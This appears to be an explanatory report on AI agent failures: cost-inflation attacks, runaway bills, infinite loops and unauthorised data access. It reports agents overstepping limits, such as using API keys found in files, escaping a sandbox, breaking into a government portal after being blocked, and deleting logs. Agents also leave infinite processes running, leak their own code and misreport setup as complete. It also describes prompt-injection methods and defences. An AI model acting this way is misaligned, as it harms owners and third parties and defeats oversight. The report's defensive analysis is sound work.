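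The main experiment covered 243 runs with six families of models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In the worst run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Any long run that starts from a short prompt will have a high ratio, so this figure does not mean that cost rose 14,293-fold. The ordinary 100-call run above has a ratio of 2,080 with no attacker. Harmless runs in the experiment had much lower ratios, with medians between 1 and 55 depending on the model, but they were also fairly short.

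Among the runs that Zhang and colleagues could price, the median attack cost about 72 cents, about fifty times the 1.4 cents of the median harmless run. That ratio is rough because the comparison included only nine harmless runs, which had a different task. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, but the researchers capped turns and spending, so an attack could cost more than that. A company that runs thousands of agents through the same compromised service could lose a lot more.

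As a defence, they had the host check four limits before every new model call:

- the number of tokens in the context and in the run;
- how fast the context is growing;
- the number of tool calls, both in total and in a row;
- the cumulative cost in dollars.

Together, the defence's checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed under each of three settings. Of 25 live attacks, the checks stopped 23, and the provider's size limit stopped the other two first. The growth check accounted for most of the stopped attacks. At its middle setting, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

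The cruder limits interfered with legitimate work. A fixed cap on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 longer jobs in one test, each with 8 to 12 steps. Applying the cap only when the context was growing suspiciously removed the interruptions and still stopped the recorded attacks. In another test, a fixed budget of 10 cents let only 13 of 24 jobs finish and cut off nine others after nine of their ten steps. A budget that could rise to 16 cents once the host had verified progress let 22 finish, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger budget alone may explain the gain. A 10-cent budget suits only small tasks, since the average code change in Dolezal's comparison cost several times that.

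Few tool developers provide such protections. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, one limited cost, and none had all four. But the audit covered software that supplies or carries tool results, not the host, where the paper argues the limits belong. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit took the same view when the team reported the problem. Projects may also have limits in settings that don't appear in the code. The audit is good evidence that owners can't rely on the tools for protection, but it doesn't show how many agents run unprotected.

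### Three runaway bills

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes the best-documented of the three cases. In July 2026 the developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription. One session wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's pay-per-token service instead, using a key from a settings file in its working folder. The developer had told the agents not to use the ChatGPT website but had said nothing about paid services. In one day the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They also used a Google key from the same file, but the live application used that key too, so the agent's share of the Google bill is unknown.

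The post supports its account of the spending well, citing invoices, a usage export and numbered lines from the session's transcript. It also quotes OpenAI's support staff confirming that the company bills such scripts separately from the subscription. The order of events is less certain. According to the title, the session reached its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts, but the line numbers put the first script at the start of the saved transcript and the limit message at the end. A session that has used up its allowance also normally can't call the model to write anything more. The agent may well have chosen the paid service before the limit stopped it. If so, stopping the agent at the limit would have been too late.

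In the second case, an agent rented far more computing capacity than it needed. DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an agent asked to join so that it could index the network for its user, and said it had a key for Amazon's cloud service. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of the case and includes the agent's messages and the members' discussion of them.

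*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) explains how the bill grew. The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the setup failed, the agent kept retrying, and each attempt created more machines. This loop added to the bill, but the servers were oversized from the first attempt. Members of the network also tried to mislead the agent and fill up its context, so they may have caused some of its activity.

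Cross wrongly names Lan Tian as the agent's operator. Lan Tian was a member of the network who watched the incident. The evidence for the agent's existence and the size of the bill is fairly good, but the explanation of how the machines multiplied is less certain.

The largest sum, $78,000, is the least well supported. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a user asked Codex on 10 July to check part of a product's user interface. The agent started 826 further tasks, switched to a more expensive model, extended the job to login systems, audits and release work, and deleted most of its logs. The $78,000 is an estimate, and the story appears to rest on this one report, by the reporter who misidentified the DN42 operator.

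The figures in the report are also hard to reconcile. It attributes about 147.9 billion tokens to just 104 of the tasks. Even if those tasks accounted for the whole $78,000, the price would be about 53 cents per million tokens. The developer in the first case paid about $7.30 per million, and at that rate 147.9 billion tokens would cost over a million dollars. Cheap cached tokens could explain much of the gap, and the counters on the user's computer may have counted the same text more than once. The rulestack case shows that sub-agents can use billions of tokens, so something of this kind may well have happened, but the $78,000 loss has not been established.

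### Why alerts did not stop the spending

Cross reports that the DN42 agent had no cost ceiling and that the user in the 826-task case had no caps or alerts. In the third case, the forum developer's organisation had a monthly spending limit of $600 on its OpenAI account, alerts at 80% and 100% of that limit, and a $600 cap on automatic top-ups. Its bill for July was still $812.47, 35% over the limit.

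A budget alert only notifies a person, and the agent keeps working until someone acts. Spending can also continue after an alert when no agent is involved. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student describes setting a £5 budget alert, leaving a model to train for about four hours at night, and finding a bill for £11,550 the next day. The $600 figure in the Codex case was supposed to be a limit, but it worked like another alert. Automatic top-ups charged the developer's card three times, for a total of $329.25, and kept the paid service available.

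The developer was also watching Codex's log, which showed no pay-per-token requests because the scripts ran as separate programs and contacted OpenAI directly. The traffic appeared only on the billing page. The subscription's limit didn't apply to these requests either, because OpenAI counts subscription use and pay-per-token use separately.

Zhang's budget check limits spending much more tightly than an alert does. In tests designed to get around the limits, spending reached at most 10.5 cents against a 10-cent limit, because the host refused the next call once the total passed the limit. But the check covers only calls that pass through the host. It would have missed the scripts in the Codex case and the servers in the DN42 case, which Amazon billed directly. A budget cap would have limited those bills only if OpenAI or Amazon had enforced it on the account, or if the agent had never had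 the key.

The forum developer paid the bill. OpenAI closed the first request for help without compensation, citing its terms of use, and Google gave the same answer about its share. Amazon cut the DN42 operator's bill to $1,894, about 29% of the original, according to Cross. The operator asked the network's members to donate toward the cost. It is unclear who, if anyone, paid for the 826 tasks.

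## Self-triggered infinite loops

The DN42 agent's repeated attempts at a failed setup are an example of what Hou and colleagues call an *infinite agentic loop*. They define it as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions "without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is a route through the software in which the result of one step starts another round of the same steps. The repeated actions can be calling a model, calling a tool or starting another agent. State-growing actions add to something that accumulates from round to round, usually the context.

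Every agent has a feedback path, because the host's ordinary loop is one. The failure is the lack of a limit on repetition. An effective limit must cover the path that repeats and stop it regardless of what the model outputs.

### Why the model's own exit is not a bound

Hou and colleagues found an example in Bisheng, a public software project that can use models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its code for web searches works like this:

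1. The program sends the message history to the model.
2. The reply carries a label giving the reason the model stopped writing. The label "tool_calls" means that the model wants a tool.
3. If the tool is web search, the program adds the model's request and a tool message to the history.
4. The program returns to step 1 for as long as the label is "tool_calls" or blank.

The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, which it will do most of the time. But the code sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit. Its "break" command exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tool requests in one reply, so the outer loop continues.

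The exit condition works only when the model behaves as intended, so it doesn't bound the loop. A model may search forever if the fact it is looking for isn't on the web, or if it has read a page with injected text telling it to search again. The history also grows every round, which raises the cost of each new search.

This flaw is easy to miss in testing. Suppose each turn ends the run with probability q, so the chance that a run is still going after n turns is (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.2, the average run takes five turns, and the chance of passing 25 is 0.8^25, or about 1 in 265. A developer who tries the agent a hundred times will probably never see a run that long. But if the agent hits a fault that never clears, q is zero and the run continues until a limit outside the model stops it.

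Now suppose that 1% of tasks contain such a fault. Out of 10,000 runs:

| Turns completed | Healthy runs still going | Stuck runs still going | Share of remaining runs that are stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,063 | 100 | 9% |
| 25 | 37 | 100 | 73% |
| 50 | fewer than 1 | 100 | 99.9% |

A cap of 25 turns would end all 100 stuck runs but also cut off 37 healthy ones. The average run would take about 5.2 turns. Without a cap, the average would be infinite because the stuck runs never end. The right cap depends on q, and a job that normally takes 200 turns needs a much higher one. Zhang's fixed cap on consecutive tool calls was too low for the longer jobs it interrupted.

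### Limits that miss the loop

Most developers build agents with a *framework*, a library that supplies the loop and the connections to tools. The popular frameworks include limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that turning this off may cause an infinite loop. OpenAI's agent toolkit raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. LangGraph has a recursion limit, CrewAI has an iteration cap, and AutoGen has termination conditions.

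Hou and colleagues say that developers nevertheless omit these limits, misconfigure them or put them in the wrong place. A misplaced limit is the hardest of these mistakes to spot. Suppose one agent writes advertisements and another reviews them. The writer is capped at 10 turns, but whenever the reviewer rejects a draft, the host restarts the writer with its counter at zero. The two agents can therefore loop forever without the writer exceeding its cap.

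Adding a cap on the outer loop prevents an infinite loop, but nested caps multiply, so even small ones can allow many attempts. With at most 10 reviews, 10 writer turns per review and 3 attempts at each tool call, the system can make 300 attempts if each turn calls one tool.

### Retrying a fault that never clears

Retrying makes sense when a server is busy, because it may be free a second later, but it won't fix a damaged record. The error message often doesn't make clear which problem occurred, and a model's instructions to finish the task favor trying again.

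Sometimes the host's code retries automatically, without any decision by the model. LiteRAG, one of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, prompts a model for a plan and then tries to convert the reply into a structured form. If the conversion fails, the code discards the error and requests another plan, with no limit on attempts. A sample assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA retries when the model returns an empty reply, adding the message "Respond with a real output." to the history before calling the model again. If the model keeps returning nothing, the code keeps adding that message, and the context gets longer each time.

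The most expensive reported case with a reasonably good source comes from Mandiant's September 2026 report. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details, drawing on a trade-press account, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). A global financial-services provider used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, and the agent could both read and write to the company's billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent then tried one correction after another, making over 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The loop ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

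These figures imply more than four calls a second, at up to $3.33 each. A model that waited for each result before making its next call would struggle to keep up that pace, so the agent probably had many calls running at once. The cost per call is nearly four times what Claude Code's average code change cost in Dolezal's comparison. Either each call carried a huge context or the bill included something other than tokens, such as large database queries. Churchill doesn't say which, or what finally stopped the agent. The case is more credible than most because Mandiant investigates incidents professionally, but the affected company is anonymous and outsiders can't check the bill.

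Churchill argues that the host should have checked a hard ceiling before every paid call, and that the agent should have stopped and asked for help when a tool failed. At $3.33 a call, a ceiling of 200 calls would have kept the bill under $700. A billing alert would not have helped. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), the activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later, long after a one-hour loop has finished. An alert on the number of calls could arrive in time to help, although this loop would have kept spending over $800 a minute until someone stopped it.

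### Agents that answer each other, or themselves

If two agents are both instructed to reply to every message, their conversation has no natural end, because each reply prompts another. This can happen without either agent malfunctioning.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a deliberate test of such a loop. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email, file access and accounts on the chat service Discord. Someone who owned neither agent told two of them, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote up the case.

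At the rate the forum developer paid in the Codex case, 60,000 tokens would cost about 44 cents. The count may leave out the resent history, which would make the true total higher. Even so, the conversation was slow and cheap, which is probably why it could go on for so long. A spending alert set at any sensible level would not have gone off.

The test followed a false alarm. The researchers had seen the agents replying back and forth, and the owner panicked and shut Flux down, but a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. A conversation that a person keeps going looks much like one that sustains itself, so the owner needs a record of what triggered each message.

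An agent can also react to its own output. In another attempt to start a loop, the researchers had Ash contact Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages, tagged with its own user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the other copy's. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange, but it had already published the code. Nothing in the set-up guaranteed that it would stop.

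The same thing could easily happen in marketing. An agent that replies to every post mentioning a shoe brand will mention the brand in its replies. Unless the host filters out posts from the agent's own account, the agent will reply to its own replies.

### The $47,000 story

Articles about agent loops often repeat a story about four agents that did market research. The Analyzer produced material, and the Verifier kept requesting more analysis. This supposedly went on for 11 days and cost the agents' owner $47,000.

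The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for this particular loss is weak. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* reports that it could find neither a named corporate victim nor a conventional post-mortem, and that the first-person posts about the loss seem to share one original author, which would make them a single source. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the experience to a team called GetOnStack, which was developing a platform to solve the same problem. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* also tells the story in the first person, using "we".

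The numbers don't add up either. The story gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658. In ZenML's version, the cost reached $47,000 over four weeks, which leaves more than $21,000 unexplained. That money may have been spent after the fourth week, as PolicyLayer's version allows. PolicyLayer, which sells limits on tool calls, thinks the dollar figure is probably genuine. It may be, but the Mandiant case is a much better example of an expensive loop.

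### Loops that an agent writes

An agent with command-line access can start a loop that continues after the agent's own run ends. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked the agent Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that file for staleness. The researcher intended each check to change the file and so prompt another check. Ash avoided that loop by writing two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, but both programs were infinite loops. Ash then declared "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. It still left the two programs running and offered to build a version for more files.

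During the nine-day relay, Flux also set up a *cron job*, a command that the computer runs on a schedule, to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

A turn limit in the host can't stop programs like these, because the agent's run is already over. A program that never calls a model is strictly an ordinary programming loop, and it wastes only processor time and disk space. But if it calls a paid service on every pass, it can spend money that the host doesn't count, as the forum developer's scripts did. The owner needs a limit on the machine, such as a rule that ends every process the agent started when its run finishes.

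Agents don't always get stuck in these loops. The researchers first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It waited about three minutes, saw no further changes and stopped.

### What the scanner found

Hou and colleagues built a scanner that looks for missing limits in an agent's code without running it. The scanner turns the code into a map of model calls, tool calls, stored messages and the conditions that link them, including links that a framework creates implicitly. It then searches the map for cycles that an agent can enter and that repeat a costly operation or add to stored state. For each cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the whole path, not counting exits that depend on the model's output.

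The researchers ran it on 6,549 public Python agent projects, and it produced 340 candidates in 264 of them. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each one and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed findings | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
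| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Other feedback, such as delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Of the scanner's 74 findings, 68 were correct, a precision of 92%. In the six false alarms, the loop was real, but the reviewers found a limit the scanner had missed, such as a default maximum of three iterations. The precision depended largely on the GPT-5.5 filter, without which only 20% of the candidates were correct. When the team ran the whole process three times, the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

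The scanner's high precision means that developers should take its warnings seriously, but precision doesn't measure how many loops the scanner missed. To look for missed loops, the researchers also used Codex and a simpler GPT-5.5 set-up, which together found seven more. But they searched only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects for missed loops.

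The true share of these projects with the problem could be a good deal higher than 0.7% (47 of 6,549). The sample also leaves out private company code, other programming languages and frameworks that the scanner doesn't support, so 0.7% isn't a reliable estimate for agent projects in general. The scanner can't find loops that arise only when an agent runs, such as those in the programs that Ash wrote.

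The figure is even less useful for estimating how often agents get stuck. Hou and colleagues confirmed that the code allows an endless loop, but they did not show that one ever took place. A flawed project that nobody uses will never loop, and in another project a server's time limit may stop the loop before it does much harm. A popular product with the same flaw might get stuck every day. Estimating that rate would require a count of runs, which the study does not include.

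### Slow progress, endless monitoring and costly side effects

A long run isn't necessarily stuck. An agent that converts one file per turn may be on its 400th turn with only 100 files left, while another may be stuck by its twelfth turn, having received the same error eleven times.

Programmers can prove that an ordinary loop will end if they can find a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero, such as the number of files left to convert. Few agent tasks have such a number, but a weaker version of this method often works. Suppose an agent has 12 failing tests to fix, and the host ends the run if 10 turns go by without a new lowest number of failures. The number can reach a new low at most 12 times, so the run can't last more than 120 turns, and it ends 10 turns after progress stops. The test results have to come from somewhere the agent can't alter, or it could reach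 a new low by deleting a test.

Progress on some tasks can't be counted. PolicyLayer describes agents with a goal so vague that no result ever counts as done, such as researching a market until they understand it. Such an agent may learn something new every turn and never finish. Hou and colleagues exclude lack of progress that isn't visible in the code, so their scanner wouldn't flag the vague goal itself. For these tasks, the owner can only decide in advance how many turns, hours or dollars to allow.

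Ash and Flux also made progress of a sort. During their nine days they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a reusable skill, which nobody had asked for. Their conversation still fits the definition because nothing they produced would have ended it.

Monitoring differs from other repeated work because the owner wants it to continue. Robinhood's planned Loops feature, which can have an agent check the market every morning, is not an infinite agentic loop, because the clock starts each run and the result of one check doesn't trigger the next. The rate still needs a limit. If each check is limited to 25 turns, a daily check can make at most 25 model calls a day, but a check every five minutes can make 7,200, which may be far too many. An expiry date also helps, because it makes the owner decide periodically whether the monitoring is still worth paying for.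 Monitoring becomes a harmful loop if the agent can add to its own schedule, or if its actions cause the events it is watching for. For example, a trading agent that buys whenever a price rises could trigger itself in a thinly traded share, where its own order pushes the price up.

The harm from a loop may also have little to do with tokens. The impacts listed in the scanner study are model bills, overloaded models, full contexts and exhausted limits on outside tools. An agent that sends an email or places an order on every turn can do more damage than any of these. With a cap of 25 turns, a marketing agent could still send the same customer 25 emails, each using perhaps a few cents' worth of tokens. A trading agent that buys $2,000 of shares per turn could spend $50,000 under the same cap, and a slow reply from the broker might be enough to start the repeated orders.

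For these agents, the host has to limit the action itself, for instance to one email per customer per day, and store the count where it survives a restart. If each new run resets the count and a scheduler restarts a failed agent every ten minutes, the agent can send one customer 144 emails a day without any single run exceeding the limit.

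## Unauthorised data access

An agent can also do harm in a single step, without looping and at almost no cost in tokens, by reading a file it should have left alone. People often disagree afterwards about whether a particular read was allowed, because "access" can mean several things. Three questions separate them:

- *Reach:* could the agent get to the data at all?
- *Permission:* did the credentials its owner gave it allow the read?
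- *Intent:* did the owner want the agent to use this data for this purpose?

An agent's access to data is unauthorised if the agent's owner did not intend it, whatever the answers to the other questions. If the data belong to someone else, that party must also have intended the access. For example, an organisation that publishes a web page intends people to read the page, but does not intend a stranger's software to look through the files behind it.

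| Case | Reach | Permission | Intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A marketing agent writing thank-you emails opens customers' refund disputes, using a key to the whole customer database | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent finds login details that somebody left exposed, and uses them | Yes | No, because nobody gave it those details | No |
| An agent enters the non-public part of a government statistics portal | Yes, through a flaw | No, because it had no account | No |
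| An agent reads a customer's file to answer a question, then sends the file to another customer | Yes | Yes | Yes for the reading, no for the sending |

The refund disputes and the misdirected file are hard to detect because the database's log shows a normal request made with a valid key. In the *Agents of Chaos* example from the previous section, Flux was allowed to read its own source code, and the harm began when it posted the code publicly.

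In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agent also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The credentials let the agent into the accounts but did not mean it had permission to use them.

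Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agent also accessed something belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal's technology chief said the company's platform "was not compromised in any way". Hugging Face said the models launched the break-in from a public sandbox for evaluating code, hosted by an outside provider. Leaving such a service open is careless, but it doesn't mean the owner agreed to its use in a break-in.

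### Broad keys, found keys and the confused deputy

Companies usually issue access keys for a whole system, but an agent needs only the part its task involves. For example, a marketing agent sending thank-you messages to last week's 200 buyers needs only their names and addresses. If its key opens a database of 50,000 customers, it can read every customer's record, and probably much more about each person than it needs. This extra access may do no harm for months, until the agent misreads an instruction or receives one from an outsider.

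Agents also pick up keys from files, as did the Codex session behind the $453 bill and the agent that deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, in 2026. When the host blocks a call and the model looks for another approach, it can use a key from a nearby file. The key rarely shows who was meant to use it.

A third mechanism, the *confused deputy* problem, is much older than language models. It occurs when a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was allowed to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no right to change those records asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler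 overwrote the bills. It had no way to separate the authority the system gave it from the file name the user supplied.

An agent's host has the same weakness when it attaches the owner's credentials to any call the model requests, regardless of who prompted it. An employee who can't open the salary file may be able to learn what it contains by openly asking the company's agent to summarise it.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) classed seven of the 11 case studies in *Agents of Chaos* as failures of identity or authorisation. In each, the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something no authorised person had requested. Prompt injection is the form of this failure in which the request arrives inside material the agent was only supposed to read.

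### The Medicare portal

An agent can gain unauthorised access to data without an attacker's involvement. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an internal model do online research into public spending on medicines, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia.

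Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent met repeated blocks and tried other ways to get the information. It then found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. In its later email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

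The government learned of the breach late. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after it knew. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) adds that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach two days later.

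Officials were much angrier about the conduct than the damage. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He also told reporters that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public.

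Marles also gave an assurance that the system had not been "in any way compromised". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which the agent made the server follow its instructions and wrote a file there. Albanese said more narrowly that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the Services Australia network, which fits the facts better. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

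Marles compared the data to something behind a fence that was not "particularly high". The weak protection made the data easier to reach, but nobody had asked or authorised the agent to access it, and neither OpenAI nor the government had intended the access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for models that had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

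In its official inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that government procedures designed for malicious attacks were poorly suited to recognising an incident like this one. The reviewers judged the incident less important for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about how prepared the country was.

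### Private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel

To steal data through an agent, an attacker usually needs the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting its owner's data and sending it to them.

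Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, even if the model is still as easy to trick. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text from people its owner trusts, an outsider can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the attacker never receives what it collects.

Owners easily overlook the ways an agent can send data out. Anything that contacts an outside server can carry information, and Willison points out that this includes loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Web search can expose the agent to strangers' text and also send data out in its queries. A marketing agent with just a customer database and an unrestricted web browser may therefore combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send that data out.

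A single tool is sometimes enough to expose private data. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could also read private code and create pull requests that others could see.

Willison listed 17 cases of this weakness in commercial products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others between April 2023 and June 2025. In September 2025, the security company Radware found another in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent leak data from the user's Gmail account without the user clicking anything (OECD, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, 2025). OpenAI patched it after Radware reported it. Researchers often find such weaknesses before criminals do, so these cases did not necessarily involve theft.

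According to Willison, the vendors fixed almost all of the listed cases promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. A vendor can do this within its own product but cannot control how users combine tools from several suppliers.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

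- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions, or another reliable check. Meta's examples include a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details, but asks before booking anything ([A] and [B]). A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms because it runs in a sandbox with no private data ([A] and [C]). An internal coding agent can change live systems, provided the host filters out material from untrusted authors ([B] and [C]).

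Meta's rule mainly adds the change of state in [C]. The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. If a trading agent reads a planted message and places a ruinous order, it leaks no data, so the trifecta doesn't apply. Meta's rule covers the order because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to a brokerage account and changes its holdings.

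Willison at first welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of [A] and [C] "safe", although untrusted input combined with the power to change things can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent that posts to a company's public blog might have no access to private data and still follow instructions on a stranger's web page about what to publish.

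Checking each session separately leaves another gap. Suppose an agent reads the web and saves a summary in a shared file. The next day, a session with access to customer records and email opens that file. If the owner treats the file as trusted, each session has only two properties, but an instruction planted on the web has still reached a session with access to private data. To close this gap, the owner has to treat anything the agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too, which could soon cover most of its output.

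Neither idea would have stopped the Medicare entry. The OpenAI agent seems to have started as a web research agent with no private data, which fits Meta's [A] and [C] example fairly closely. During the run, without any prompt injection, it broke into a sensitive system belonging to someone else. Meta warns that the rule isn't sufficient against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

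### Tests of injection and of keeping within permissions

Developers have tried to avoid these restrictions by filtering out injected instructions or training models to ignore them. Willison calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each failure.

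*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and 12 other researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much it helps attackers to learn from a system's responses. As Willison recounts, the team tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, which is persuading a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Earlier evaluations typically used a fixed list of attack texts, but this team adapted its attacks to each defence. Some attacks used a second model that observed the defended system's responses and improved its attempts over several rounds. Others generated many candidates and kept revising the promising ones.

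Most of the 12 defences then failed against more than 90% of attacks, and 500 people competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated all of them. These figures are over a year old and describe particular defences, so they don't give a failure rate for today's models. But they show that a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks can be almost meaningless.

In July 2026, Kodathala published a test of 15 models on eight attack scenarios derived from *Agents of Chaos*. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Prices varied twentyfold, and the most expensive model refused only half. These scores are rough because there were only eight scenarios. A model that gives in to 30% of such attacks would still refuse all eight about 6% of the time, so with 15 models in the test, a perfect score could be partly luck. Still, the spread is wide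 enough that choosing a different model can change the risk considerably.

Kodathala then put a gateway between the models and their tools. It runs on a separate machine, verifies which user sent the latest message, and checks every tool call against rules the agent cannot read or change. With the gateway in place, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the 15 models. Kodathala built the gateway and designed it with the same collection of incidents in mind, which makes the result less impressive.

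The gateway blocked all nine of the *Agents of Chaos* cases it was meant to handle. A policy that checked what each call would do, but not who was behind it, blocked four. The difference suggests that many of these attacks depended on requests that would have been fine coming from the right person, which is the confused deputy problem.

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools. On its banking part, the models requested seven actions that served the attacker. The gateway stopped all seven but also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. With *spotlighting*, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, two injections succeeded. Seven actions are too few for a reliable rate, but the blocked payment points to a real drawback, since a legitimate payment to a new supplier can look much like a fraudulent one.

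Kodathala also describes gaps in the gateway. When two agent hosts left their built-in tools on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Identity checks do little when injected instructions run with the owner's authority, for example when the owner asks the agent to read an email with instructions hidden in it. Only rules on things such as amounts and recipients can then stop the action. A series of individually permitted calls can still produce a result nobody wanted.

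GPT-6 Astra never overstepped its permission in the OpenAI test, where the pressure to do so came from the task itself, much as it did in the Medicare case. This is good evidence that this kind of overreach has become rarer in OpenAI's newer models. It is weak evidence of resistance to injection, because a model that never oversteps on its own initiative might still believe a forged message that appears to come from its owner.

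### The Drift theft

Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials and use them without involving the agent. Drift is an AI chat service that companies put on their websites to talk with visitors and pass promising ones to the sales team. It needs to read and update customer records, so many companies connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Drift held an access token for each connection.

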